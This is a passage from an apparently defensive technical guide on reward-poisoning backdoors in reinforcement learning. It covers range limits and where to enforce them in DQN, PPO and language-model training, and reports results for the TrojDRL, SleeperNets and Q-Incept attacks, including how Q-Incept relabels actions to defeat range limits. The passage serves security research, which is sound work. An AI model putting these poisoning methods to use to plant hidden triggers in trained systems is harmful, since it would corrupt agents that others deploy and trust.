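The reward of 0.6 for staying in Rich protected the agent in the two-step task. The attacker could not lower it because the target policy also stays in Rich. But if every episode starts in Poor, an agent that follows the target policy never reaches Rich, so the attacker can lower that reward too without having to keep lowering it forever. Switching to Rich is then worth 0 and staying in Poor is worth 0.5, so the attack succeeds with the same range of 0 to 1 that ruled it out before.

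An attacker with this access sets the reward to L for everything except the target actions in states that the target policy visits. An agent that departs from the policy receives L at every step until it returns to one of those states. The range limit can therefore rule out the attack if the departure leads back to a valuable state on the target policy's path, or if the target policy earns so little that receiving L repeatedly is no worse.

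A small difference in reward can decide whether the attack works, as the choice between ending the episode and going to Prosper shows. The target policy ends the episode and never visits Prosper, so an attacker who can falsify rewards there can lower the return the agent expects from going there from 99 to 0. Ending the episode also yields 0, so the two actions are equal and the attack fails. The attack would succeed if the true reward for ending the episode were 0.1.

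In the delivery task, the shortcut rejoins the long route just before the last move. The attacker can't lower the reward for that move without also lowering what the target policy earns, so a range of 0 to 1 still rules the attack out. The range no longer rules it out if the agent counts its moves and learns separate values for each step, because reaching the last stretch on the second move is then a different state from reaching it on the fifth. The attacker can make the shortcut worthless by setting the reward for an early delivery to 0 without changing the reward for a late one. If the agent can observe the time, the trainer should treat time as part of the state when applying the test.

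Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues developed a general test for attackers with this access. They assume a linear Markov decision process, in which the reward for each state and action is a weighted sum of d features, φ(s, a)·θ, and the transition probabilities are linear in the same features. An ordinary table of states and actions is a special case with one feature for each pair. The test searches for false weights θ† that give the largest possible margin ε, subject to three constraints:

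- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action is worth at least ε more than any other action.
- In those states, the target action keeps its true reward, so the attacker pays nothing while the agent does what the attacker wants.
- At each step of the episode, the length of the vector θ† is at most √d.

This is a convex program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve reliably. The attack is possible if and only if the largest margin, ε*, is above 0. A larger margin also reduces the effort the attack takes, because the number of times the agent departs from the target policy is at most its regret divided by ε*.

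If ε* is positive, the attack works against every learner whose regret grows more slowly than T. If ε* is zero or negative, there is at least one such learner that the attacker can't steer with only a small amount of reward manipulation. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues proved this for a version of LSVI-UCB, an algorithm that estimates action values by regression and adds a bonus for exploration. For the proof to work, they had to strengthen the algorithm's regularisation, which pulls the estimates towards zero. A zero or negative ε* therefore doesn't guarantee that the algorithm a trainer uses would resist the attack.

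The program's third constraint restricts the weights rather than the rewards, so anyone using the program to judge a range limit should also replace that constraint with L ≤ φ(s, a)·θ† ≤ U for every state and action. The difference matters in the task with Poor and Rich, for which Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report ε* = −0.1. This figure is correct if false rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and episodes can start in either state. The original constraint alone would allow a reward of −1 for switching, and the attack would succeed. If all episodes start in Poor, ε* is 0.25 even with the range limit.

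They tested the program on three simulated control tasks: a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah, a car that has to climb a hill, and a pendulum. The attacker wanted the robot to run backwards, the car to climb the opposite hill, and the pendulum to stay at 90 degrees instead of upright. These tasks are not linear, so they trained neural networks to find features that make them approximately linear. Each training run produced different features, and the program classified some versions of the same task as vulnerable and others as robust. They collected 100 versions of each class and attacked each one for up to 20,000 episodes.

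| Task | Classified as vulnerable: attacker reached the goal | Classified as robust: attacker failed to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The program predicted most outcomes correctly, but it more often made the dangerous mistake of classifying a vulnerable version as robust than the opposite mistake. In 7% to 12% of the versions it classified as robust, the attacker still got the intended behaviour. It is also unclear what a "robust" result implies for the original task, because another set of features for the same task can be vulnerable. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues conclude that the program accurately predicts attacks in the original environments, but acknowledge elsewhere that this may not be guaranteed.

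The same researchers describe an attack for which the attacker doesn't need to know the task in advance, but learns what it needs during training. The attack keeps every reward between 0 and 1. Its total contamination grows roughly with T^(3/4), which is faster than the √T of the combined attack on rewards and actions but still a shrinking share of training as T grows. The proof depends on many conditions, including that the attacker's first stage succeeds, so it is weaker evidence than the result for an attacker who knows the task.

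### Small changes to every reward

Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who can falsify every reward but can move each one by at most Δ. This attacker can change the value of any action by at most Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ). To make the agent prefer a worse action, the attacker can lower the value of the best action by this amount and raise the other by the same amount. The order of the two can't change if 2Δ/(1 − γ) is smaller than the gap between them. No attack can therefore work if

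Δ < (1 − γ)/2 × gap

where the gap is the difference in Q* between the best action and the second best, in the state where that difference is smallest. Zhang and colleagues proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action value, will then settle on the honest policy despite the attack. To rule out one particular target policy, it is enough for Δ to be below the same expression calculated for the state where the target action is furthest from the best one.

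The theorems also give a level above which an attack always exists, which is (1 + γ)/2 times the largest gap that the attacker has to overcome. For the same gap, this is 19 times the safe level at γ = 0.9 and 199 times at γ = 0.99. The theorems don't establish whether an attack exists between the two levels.

Zhang and colleagues tested a row of five states in which the attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall. They calculated that the agent is safe if Δ is below 0.0069 and that an attack exists if Δ is above 0.132. These figures fit a discount factor of 0.9. With that discount factor, walking right from the left-most state is worth about 0.385, and walking into the wall once before doing so is worth about 0.247, a gap of 0.139.

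They tried two attacks on this task over 100,000 steps. With Δ = 0.2 and an attack that followed a fixed rule, the agent's estimates disagreed with the target policy for 9,430 steps on average. With Δ = 1 and an attack that adjusted its false rewards to the agent's estimates, they disagreed for only about 30. Larger changes can evidently make an attack much faster, so limiting them may delay an attack even when it doesn't prevent it.

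A range limit alone can never satisfy the safety condition. If honest rewards lie between L and U, no gap can exceed (U − L)/(1 − γ), so the safe level of Δ is at most (U − L)/2. But every reward in the range is at least (U − L)/2 from one end of the range, so an attacker can change it by that much without leaving the range. In the row of five states, honest rewards run from −0.1 to 0.9 if the 0.1 penalty also applies to the move into the goal. An attacker could raise a reward of −0.1 by 1, which is about 145 times the safe amount.

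Zhang and colleagues suggest making tasks harder to attack by designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. This helps if something other than the range restricts the attacker, such as a sensor that can only be off by a fixed amount. Multiplying all rewards by 10 would then make the gaps ten times larger while Δ stayed the same. Rescaling doesn't help if the range limit is the only restriction.

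## Set the limit and enforce it where training reads the rewards

A range limit rules out an attack only if L and U are the right numbers and the program applies them to every reward the agent learns from. The code is short, but it is easy to put it in the wrong place or run it after an outlier has affected training.

### What to do with a reward outside the range

In 2025 Rathbun and colleagues gave the simplest possible detector. It labels a reward r as

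adversarial if r < L or r > U, and benign otherwise

where L and U are the ends of the natural range. If the trainer knows that range exactly, the detector never raises a false alarm, because the honest task can't produce a reward outside it. For the same reason the detector doesn't affect what the agent learns from honest rewards. It misses every false reward inside the range, and a flagged reward may come from a software fault, such as a value in the wrong units, which the trainer would also want to know about.

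The program can clip a flagged reward, discard it, or stop and raise an alarm. Clipping keeps the false reward in the data and moves it to the end of the range that suits the attacker. The bandit agent, for example, has 10,000 stored rewards with a mean of 0.8. If an attacker changes 100 of them to −3,000, clipping to between 0 and 1 turns those into zeros and leaves a mean of about 0.792. Discarding them leaves a mean of about 0.8.

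Discarding lets an attacker delete honest records by overwriting their rewards with values outside the range. This is a weaker attack than falsifying rewards within the range. If the true rewards are all 0 or 1, an attacker who deletes only 1s has to delete 6,000 of them to lower the mean to 0.5, but changing 1s to 0s takes only 3,000 changes. Deleting a reward has the same effect on the mean as replacing it with the average of the remaining rewards. That average is at least L, so deleting a reward can never lower the mean further than replacing it with L.

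In longer tasks, Q-learning can skip a single flagged record because it learns from one step at a time. If an algorithm adds up rewards along an episode, leaving one out changes the return of every earlier step, so the program should discard the episode up to and including the flagged reward.

Whichever the trainer chooses, the program should record every reward that falls outside the range. If it clips them without a record, it hides what is likely to be the trainer's best evidence of an attack. When the range is exact, a single flagged reward in a million steps is enough reason to stop and investigate, since whoever wrote it may have written others inside the range.

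### Choosing L and U

The natural range is usually the right choice, and the trainer can often work it out from the code that computes the reward. For a reward with several parts, the sum of the parts' lowest values is a safe L, and the sum of their highest values is a safe U. A warehouse robot that loses 0.1 on every move, loses another 0.5 for a collision and gains 1 for a delivery has a range of −0.6 to 0.9. The range must cover the same unit of time as the reward the learner receives. Many Atari agents repeat each action for four frames, and if the program adds the rewards from those frames, a game that gives 0 to 1 per frame can give up to 4 per action.

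Trainers often limit rewards to between −1 and 1 out of habit. If the task's own rewards range only from 0 to 1, this lets an attacker impose penalties that the task never does, such as the one that made the attack on the delivery robot possible. Rathbun and colleagues suspect that their highway-merging task was so hard to attack partly because it has no penalties. They also point to how fast agents learn the task and the fact that a crash ends the episode at once, so it is unclear how much the missing penalties contributed.

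Sometimes the range isn't known in advance, such as when the reward is the profit on a trade. A program could then use the lowest and highest rewards seen so far as L and U. In their experiments, Rathbun and colleagues limited attackers to the range of the genuine rewards up to that point. But a trainer can't tell which early rewards are genuine. A single false reward of −99 in the first hour sets L to −99 for the rest of training, and every later false reward down to that value will pass.

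Percentiles are less fragile. van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that the minimum and maximum are sensitive to outliers, and give a rule for tracking percentiles instead. They apply it to the values a network learns to predict, but it works for rewards too. To keep an upper limit u that 0.5% of rewards exceed, the program updates it after each reward:

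u ← u + η(1[r > u] − 0.005)

The term 1[r > u] is 1 if the reward exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. Each reward moves the limit by less than η, however extreme the reward is. Once the limit has settled, an attacker who inflates fewer than 0.5% of rewards can't push the limit above the highest unaltered rewards. Several of the backdoor attacks described earlier altered a smaller share than that.

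Percentile limits also cut off rare legitimate rewards. If one step in 1,000 earns 1 and all others earn 0, the upper limit settles at about 0, and clipping to that limit removes the task's only reward.

It is safer to measure the range on rewards that an attacker can't have touched, such as those from a trusted copy of the simulator, and then keep it fixed. The measurement should include policies that succeed and policies that fail badly. An untrained agent rarely reaches the highest rewards, so using a range measured only on its behaviour would later cause legitimate successes to be flagged. If successes are still flagged, a person should check those rewards before widening the range.

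### Why rescaling is not a range limit

Many training programs rescale rewards by running statistics, either instead of clipping them or as well. van Hasselt and colleagues track the statistics as follows:

m ← (1 − η)m + ηr

v ← (1 − η)v + ηr²

σ = √(v − m²)

Here m is the running mean, v is the running mean of the squares, and σ is the standard deviation. The program then replaces r with (r − m)/σ. Setting η = 1/t at step t gives every reward so far equal weight, while a constant η gives more weight to recent ones.

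A single false reward can shrink all the others because it enters these statistics. Suppose an agent has received 9,999 genuine rewards with mean 0 and variance 1, and then receives a false reward of 1,000. The squares of the 10,000 rewards add up to about 1,010,000, so they average about 101. The mean reward is 0.1, which is too small to change the variance noticeably, so σ rises from 1 to about 10 and the program shrinks genuine rewards about tenfold.

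The false reward itself becomes about 99.5. Clipping it afterwards, say at 10, doesn't undo the damage because σ has already changed, so the program has to clip rewards before it updates the statistics. The table assumes a natural range of −5 to 5 and a typical honest reward of 1.

| Processing | Typical honest reward | False reward of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,000 |
| Rescale | 0.1 | 99.5 |
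| Rescale, then clip at 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Clip at 5, then rescale | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Rescaling alone leaves the false reward 1,000 times as large as a typical genuine one. Clipping after rescaling reduces the ratio to 100, and clipping before rescaling reduces it to 5.

van Hasselt and colleagues proved that no rescaled value can exceed √((1 − η)/η), whatever the original values were. With η = 1/10,000 the bound is just under 100. This protects a neural network from a sudden huge update, which is what they wanted it for, but it works by shrinking everything else. A false reward of a million would also end up just under 100, while honest rewards would shrink ten-thousandfold.

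If all rewards count equally towards σ, the effect fades slowly. The false reward of 1,000 still inflates σ by about 40% after a million honest rewards. An attacker who repeats it once every 10,000 steps, a poisoning rate of 0.01%, can keep honest rewards at about a tenth of their proper size indefinitely.

With a larger η, the statistics recover sooner from an outlier. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a network to predict numbers up to 1,023, with 65,535 appearing once in every 1,000 examples. Their method did best with η at about 0.3, where no rescaled value can exceed about 1.5 and the statistics recover within a few dozen steps. But σ then depends on only a handful of recent values, and their appendix shows that a large η badly distorts the distribution of the rescaled values even when there are no outliers.

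Shrinking rewards severely can stop learning altogether. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports a test on Catch, a game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. An actor-critic agent scored 0.993 with rewards at their normal size, but 0.008, close to random play, with rewards a thousand times smaller. Adding Pop-Art, the rescaling method of van Hasselt and colleagues, made no difference at that size, although it restored learning when rewards were a thousand times too large. The test didn't include a tenfold reduction, which might do little harm. To shrink honest rewards a thousandfold in the example above, the attacker would need a false reward of about 100,000, which is as easy to write as 1,000 if the program checks nothing.

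### Where to put the check

Programs usually clip rewards in a wrapper, a layer of code around the environment that adjusts what passes to the agent. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) lists clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 among the standard wrappers for Atari games. Clipping there limits false rewards that come from the environment or the link to it, but many algorithms store rewards after that point and read them later.

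Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an agent that works this way, called a deep Q-network or DQN. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It carries out an action and receives a reward.
2. It stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state in the replay buffer.
3. It draws 32 stored records at random.
4. For each record it computes a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and moves the network's estimate towards it.

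A wrapper clips the reward in the first of these steps, but the agent learns from it in the last. Anyone who edits the buffer in between can change a clipped reward of 1 to 99, and the network will learn from 99. The attacker that Rathbun and colleagues described in 2025 edits stored episodes before the agent uses them. The check therefore has to run on the records drawn from the buffer, immediately before the program computes the targets.

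The program also has to apply the limit every time it reads a record. It adds one record per step and draws 32, so it uses each record about 32 times on average before overwriting it, and an attacker can edit the record between uses. Thirty-two comparisons take almost no computation compared with an update of the network.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, collects a batch of steps, computes returns from the rewards and then trains on the same batch several times. An attacker who can edit the computed returns can therefore manipulate training without touching the rewards. Checking the returns helps much less than checking the rewards, because an honest return can be anywhere from 0 to 100 when rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. The attacker could change a return by up to 100 while staying in range. The program should check the rewards, immediately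 compute the returns from the checked copy, and store the returns where other processes can't write.

The check should come before any code that changes honest rewards. Otherwise it would reject harmless shaping rewards, such as the −1s in the two-state example. Rescaling causes a similar problem, because the natural range in rescaled units shifts whenever σ changes. The program should store the original rewards, because it can't run an exact check later from the rescaled ones alone.

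The check also works only if the attacker cannot change L, U or the code that enforces them, so it offers little protection against malware that controls the whole training process.

### What the limit costs the honest task

Limiting rewards to their natural range leaves every unmanipulated reward unchanged, so it does not reduce performance. Performance losses come from setting a narrower range.

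Suppose an agent can choose between a route that earns 1 at each of three steps and a route that earns 10 once. Without a limit, the second route earns more (10 compared with 3). Clipping at 1 reduces the 10 to 1, so the first route earns more (3 compared with 1) and the agent learns the wrong behaviour. Dividing all rewards by 10 before clipping at 1 avoids this, because the totals become 0.3 and 1. This has the same effect as clipping the original rewards at 10.

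The same thing happens in real games. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that in Ms. Pac-Man a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600, but DQN clips both to 1. When most rewards are larger than the limit, the agent learns to collect rewards as often as possible, regardless of their size.

A narrow range does have a security benefit in such games, because a natural range that includes rare large rewards also lets the attacker use large false ones. Suppose the attacker wants the agent to end the game when it sees the trigger, and playing on would earn 50 more pellets, worth 1,250 points. Ignoring discounting, a false reward of 1,600 is enough, and it falls within the natural range. If the trainer clips rewards at 1, the pellets are worth 50 in total and the false reward at most 1, so the attack fails.

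A trainer who has estimated the continuation values doesn't need such a strict limit. Clipping at 100 leaves the pellets worth 1,250 and limits the false reward to 100, which rules out the attack by a wide margin. A ghost would still be worth four pellets, so the agent would have some reason to chase it.

### How clipping affected scores

Mnih and colleagues introduced their version of clipping so they could use the same network and settings for seven games whose scores differ greatly in scale. During training they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, but they evaluated the agents on the games' real scores. This kept updates to the network at a similar size and let them use one learning rate for every game. They acknowledged that clipping could hurt performance because the agent can't tell a large reward from a small one.

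This rule keeps only the sign of each reward. That makes little difference in games with whole-number scores, but it makes the rule a poor defence where rewards can be fractions. If an attacker changes a reward from 0 to 0.01, the program enlarges it to 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe the 2015 version of DQN as clipping rewards to between −1 and 1, which leaves 0.01 unchanged.

Removing the clipping without replacing it makes training much harder, because the size of the network's updates then varies so much between games that no single learning rate suits them all. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured these updates in 57 Atari games. Across 95% of the games, the typical size varied by a factor of more than a million without clipping, almost ten thousand with clipping, and less than a hundred with Pop-Art instead of clipping.

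With Pop-Art in place of clipping, the agent scored at least as well on 32 of the 57 games. The median change was +0.4% and the mean change +34%, so a few games improved a lot while the typical game barely changed. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly for a large reward, but scored less in the long run than the clipped agent, which shot at everything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore anything more than about a dozen seconds ahead.

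Clipping mattered far more when one network had to learn all the games at once. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained such a network on the 57 games and scored it on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%.

| Agent | Median score with clipping | Median score without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
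| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

IMPALA is an actor-critic method that spreads training over many machines. Without clipping or Pop-Art, the games with the largest returns dominated its updates, and it learned almost nothing on the typical game. With Pop-Art, removing the clipping lowered its score by less than four percentage points. This is encouraging for a trainer who wants to widen a traditional clip to each game's natural range. Such a limit would leave genuine rewards unclipped, so the agent should score about 107%, provided the limit check runs before Pop-Art updates its statistics.

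*Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that clipping rewards gave a significantly higher mean score on Atari than the other methods it compared. The paper suggests that collecting as many rewards as possible, whatever their size, happens to suit many Atari games. Clipping may not have the same advantage in a task whose most important reward is rare and large.

Current software still uses both practices. Rathbun and colleagues cite the example of CleanRL, an open-source library whose PPO code they used in their experiments. Settings vary by library and task, so a trainer who wants to rely on existing code as a defence has to check what range it uses, whether it clips before or after rescaling, and whether it updates the rescaling statistics from raw or clipped rewards.

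### Learned rewards and language models

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, whether the reward has a natural range depends on where it comes from. If a program marks each answer right or wrong, the reward is 0 or 1, and a check can reject any other value. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses rewards of this kind. The paper also studies the effects of "clipping", which there means limiting how much a single update can change the model's behaviour. PPO has the same feature, and a configuration setting with that name doesn't limit rewards.

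In other cases the reward comes from a second network that has learned to predict which outputs people prefer. Its scores have no natural range, because training determines only which outputs score higher than others. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* rescaled its predicted rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05 so that it could keep the settings it used for ordinary rewards. To limit the range, a trainer has to measure it on trusted outputs or choose one, and should apply the limit before any rescaling.

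Clipping a learned reward can even help. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studied agents whose reward is noisy because it comes from a network that is still learning alongside them. It tested clipping with two reward formulas on three kinds of task. At worst, accuracy at counting objects fell by about 3.5%. Accuracy at recognising digits stayed almost the same with one formula and rose by 1% to 1.5% with the other. In a task where agents discover skills on their own, clipping led to about 23 more skills with one formula. Clipping probably helps because it removes some of the noise.

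Many language-model training programs generate several answers to the same question, then rescale each reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If one answer in a group of 16 gets a false reward of 1,000, and eight of the others are right and seven are wrong, the standard deviation is about 242. The gap between the rescaled rewards for right and wrong answers then shrinks from about 2 to 0.004, so the model learns almost nothing from the correct rewards in that group. Other groups are unaffected.

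Requiring rewards of 0 or 1 prevents this, but rescaling can still amplify a false reward that passes the check. If all 16 answers are wrong and the attacker marks one as right, the mean is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. After rescaling, the false reward becomes about 3.9 and the others about −0.26. The attacker gains most on the hardest questions, where no correct answers also earn a 1.

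Language models that act over many turns, for example by using tools, often receive small rewards along the way. These are a form of reward shaping, and clipping can break it. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each of three steps forward and loses 3 for falling back to the start, so a full circle earns nothing. If the program clips the penalty to −1, each circle earns 2, and the agent can keep gaining reward by repeating it.

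*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checked for this problem in a method that clips the rewards for individual turns. Clipping changed between 0.4% and 5.2% of turns, depending on the task. In three training runs on simulated household tasks, circles occurred in 1.2% to 1.5% of attempts, and clipping removed slightly more reward on average than it added, so the models had evidently not learned to exploit it. The study doesn't claim that the clipped reward preserves the best policy or that a model could never exploit it. A trainer can avoid the risk by checking the task's own rewards first, then adding the unclipped shaping rewards from trusted code.

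## Measure the limit against backdoor attacks

The condition on continuation values applies to an agent that learns every value accurately, which neural networks often fail to do, so a trainer also needs experiments to judge whether a range limit stops backdoors in practice. In the main experiments, published in 2025, Rathbun and colleagues tested three attacks while holding the false rewards within a range. The limit stopped the two older attacks on some tasks but not others, and it did little against the third, a new attack designed to stay inside the range.

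### Two older attacks under a limit

The researchers trained agents with PPO on seven tasks. Four are Atari games: Q*bert, Frogger, Pacman and Breakout. The others are Highway Merge, Safety Car and CAGE-2, in which the agent defends a computer network. Each task had one target action. The trigger was a small checkerboard in the corner of the image. Safety Car and CAGE-2 don't use images, so their trigger was signalled by an extra number, which was 1 when the trigger was present and 0 otherwise.

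The researchers limited rewards to the range of genuine rewards seen so far. This is slightly stricter than a fixed natural range because an untrained agent may not have earned the highest reward yet. For each attack and poisoning rate, they trained five agents from different random starting points (seeds) and averaged the results over 100 episodes.

The older attacks were *SleeperNets*, which adjusts each false reward to cancel the continuation value, and *TrojDRL*, which uses false rewards of a fixed size c and sometimes overrides the agent's action. The researchers set c to 100, so the limit always cut *TrojDRL*'s false rewards to the ends of the range, where they are strongest under the general condition.

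The table gives the attack success rates.

| Task | Target action | Poisoning rate | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | Move right | 0.3% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| | | 0.1% | 20.0% | 15.4% |
| Frogger | Move down | 0.3% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| | | 0.1% | 45.9% | 44.0% |
| Pacman | Stand still | 0.3% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| | | 0.1% | 42.7% | 48.9% |
| Breakout | Stand still | 0.1% | 100% | 99.3% |
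| | | 0.05% | 100% | 99.1% |
| CAGE-2 | Do nothing | 1% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| | | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Highway Merge | Merge right | 10% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| | | 7.5% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Safety Car | Accelerate | 0.1% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| | | 0.05% | 84.0% | 53.4% |

At the higher rates, both attacks failed almost completely in Frogger, CAGE-2 and Highway Merge, and their success rates stayed below 14% in Pacman. In Breakout, both succeeded almost every time.

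The limit probably caused most of the attack's failure in Highway Merge. In the 2024 experiments by Rathbun and colleagues, which had no limit, *TrojDRL* had success rates of 17% and 57% there while altering only 0.5% of training steps. With the limit, its success rate never passed 4%, even when it altered 10% of steps.

The results for Q*bert suggest that the exact value of L matters. Without a limit, *TrojDRL* reached a success rate of 88% using false rewards of 1 and −1. When rewards were limited to the natural range of 0 to 1, it could still give 1 for the target action but could no longer penalise the others, and its success rate fell to at most 22.5%. The game has six actions, so an agent that chose at random would pick the target action, moving right, about 17% of the time. The two sets of experiments used different versions of the attack, so the comparison is loose, but it supports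 setting L at the task's true minimum rather than at −1.

Some of the averages come from training runs with very different results. *SleeperNets* averaged 55.6% in Q*bert with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, so the backdoor probably worked in some runs and hardly at all in others. A trainer who deploys a single agent could therefore get a result far from the average.

In Frogger and Pacman, both attacks worked much better when they altered fewer steps. Rathbun and colleagues report this but don't explain it. The limit may keep the false rewards too small to make the target action the best choice. The more triggered steps the agent sees, the more accurately it would then learn that the action is a bad one. With few examples, it may overestimate the action's value. If so, the limit protects the agent only once it has learned enough about triggered states.

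Clipping may also have weakened *SleeperNets* in a way that an attacker could easily fix. If the attack subtracts a continuation value of 5, the target action gets 1 − 5 = −4 and any other action gets −1 − 5 = −6. Clipping at 0 turns both into 0, so the target action loses its advantage. An attacker who knew about the limit would choose a different formula. The problem can't fully explain the results, though, since *SleeperNets* still beat *TrojDRL* in Safety Car.

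### Tasks where one action costs little

The general condition explains much of the difference between tasks. In Breakout, where standing still for a step rarely matters, the gap between the continuation values is close to zero. A narrower reward range would not help there, because even a small difference in reward exceeds that gap.

Rathbun and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the results in Safety Car, where the robot accelerates weakly and one wrong step has little effect. They are less sure why CAGE-2 was so hard to attack, but suspect it is because there are many actions and doing nothing is a poor choice in every state.

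A target action that does little harm when taken once can still do serious damage when repeated. During training the trigger appears on scattered steps, but after deployment the attacker may be able to keep it in view. A Breakout player who stands still for a hundred steps will probably miss the ball. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports the damage from several kinds of *TrojDRL* backdoor. In Breakout the agents' average return was 445 in normal play and 33 under attack. In Space Invaders it fell from 722 to 114.

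A trainer can estimate how exposed a task is before running any attack:

1. Train an agent on trusted rewards and run it in a trusted simulator.
2. Pick a sample of states and continue from each one twice, once with the agent's own action and once with the suspected target action.
3. Let the agent choose every later action in both cases.
4. Subtract the discounted rewards that follow the target action from those that follow the agent's own action, leaving out the immediate reward.

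The result is an estimate of the gap in each state. Where chance affects the outcome, the trainer has to repeat the comparison and average the results. If the gap is smaller than U − L in 95% of the states, an agent that learns accurately would take the target action in about 95% of triggered states, even with the limit in force. A neural network may do worse, because it tends to apply what it learns in one state to similar ones.

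### An attack that relabels actions

The new attack, Q-Incept, gets around the condition because most of the reward that makes the target action look good is genuine. The attacker edits stored episodes before the agent learns from them and inserts the trigger into a small share of the observations. If the agent's action led to a good outcome, the attacker changes the recorded action to the target action. The agent then learns to credit the good outcome to taking the target action when the trigger is present. If the outcome was poor, the attacker leaves the recorded action unchanged, so the agent associates other actions with bad results.

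The attacker also falsifies the immediate rewards, but only within the range. It gives the highest reward seen so far to triggered steps that show the target action, and the lowest to those that show another action.

The attacker must estimate action values from the agent's experience to find the good outcomes. Rathbun and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that the attacker therefore needs to read the agent's rewards as well as alter data.

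The choice between ending the episode and going to Prosper shows why the range no longer matters. With γ = 0.99 and a range of 0 to 1, falsifying rewards alone fails, because going to Prosper is worth 99 and ending the episode is worth at most 1. Now suppose the agent goes to Prosper, and the attacker changes the recorded action to ending the episode. The recorded next state is still Prosper, with its 99 in later rewards. If the attacker also sets the immediate reward to 1, ending the episode appears to be worth 1 + 99 = 100, more than the 99 for going to Prosper when that action is recorded correctly.

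Both immediate rewards, 1 and 0, lie within the natural range. In terms of the general condition, relabelling gives the target action the continuation value of the best alternative, so the gap disappears and the condition becomes

U − L > 0

Every range that lets the agent learn anything meets this condition. The false reward only has to break a tie, so no choice of L and U prevents the attack.

### What the two theorems assume

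Rathbun and colleagues proved two theorems about an idealised version of the attack. First, the target action is the best choice in every triggered state, whatever policy the agent follows. Second, a policy is best for the clean states of the poisoned task exactly when it is best for the honest task. An agent that learned perfectly would therefore acquire the backdoor and lose none of its benign return.

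The idealised attacker knows the exact value of every action under the agent's current policy. When the agent picks the target action in a triggered state, the task actually continues as if the agent had picked the best action. A real attacker can only estimate these values, and can only edit records of past steps. The proofs also require that the honest task never produces an observation with the trigger, and that each triggered observation corresponds to exactly one clean observation.

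The theorems also require the attacker to subtract any reward added to a triggered step from the reward for the step before. Otherwise, the agent would learn to seek out triggered states. The range keeps the earlier reward from going below L, so if it is already at L, the target action gets no bonus. In the Prosper example, both actions would then be worth 99. The figure of 100 holds only if the reward for the step before Start was close to 1.

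The proof allows a tie, since it shows only that the target action is at least as good as any other. The working version of Q-Incept avoids ties by giving the target action the highest reward seen so far, whether or not the previous step's reward can offset the change. Rathbun and colleagues found that this made the attack more successful and kept the agents' returns similar.

### How well relabelling worked

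The next table shows Q-Incept's results under the same limit, with the benign return under *SleeperNets* for comparison. Returns are in each task's own units, and higher is better, including for the negative values in CAGE-2.

| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept: attack success rate | Q-Incept: benign return | SleeperNets: benign return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 18,381 | 16,840 |
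| | 0.1% | 100% | 17,749 | 17,320 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 392 | 367 |
| | 0.1% | 89.5% | 438 | 413 |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 583 | 666 |
| | 0.1% | 60.1% | 457 | 585 |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 461 | 443 |
| | 0.05% | 100% | 456 | 457 |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | −45.5 | −50.2 |
| | 0.5% | 30.6% | −44.2 | −57.8 |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 14.85 | 15.14 |
| | 7.5% | 53.0% | 14.90 | 15.15 |
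| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| | 0.05% | 100% | 11.5 | 10.4 |

At the higher rate, the attack succeeded every time in five tasks. In Frogger and Pacman, where the older attacks had succeeded less than 14% of the time, altering only 0.3% of steps was enough.

A trainer would get little warning from the benign returns. Except in Pacman, they were about as high under Q-Incept as under the attacks that mostly failed. At the higher rates, returns under *TrojDRL* were within 6% of those under *SleeperNets* in every task except Safety Car, where they were 10.9 under *TrojDRL* and 9.2 under *SleeperNets*. Rathbun and colleagues describe Q-Incept's effect on honest performance as minimal.

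A further experiment shows that Q-Incept works because it relabels actions, not because of its choice of steps or its false rewards. Rathbun and colleagues ran it on CAGE-2 at a poisoning rate of 1% without changing any recorded actions, and the success rate fell from 93% to below 5%, about the same as *TrojDRL*'s. They tried this on only one task, but the result agrees with the theory, since Q-Incept without relabelling is again an attack on rewards alone.

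The attack can work with very few poisoned steps. In Q*bert, its success rate was still 98.3% when 0.03% of steps were poisoned, or 4,500 out of 15 million. At 0.01%, or 1,500 steps, the success rate fell to 21.1%, close to the rate for random choice. In most tasks, the attacker changed the recorded action in about half of the poisoned steps. In CAGE-2 the share rose to about 87% by the end of training.

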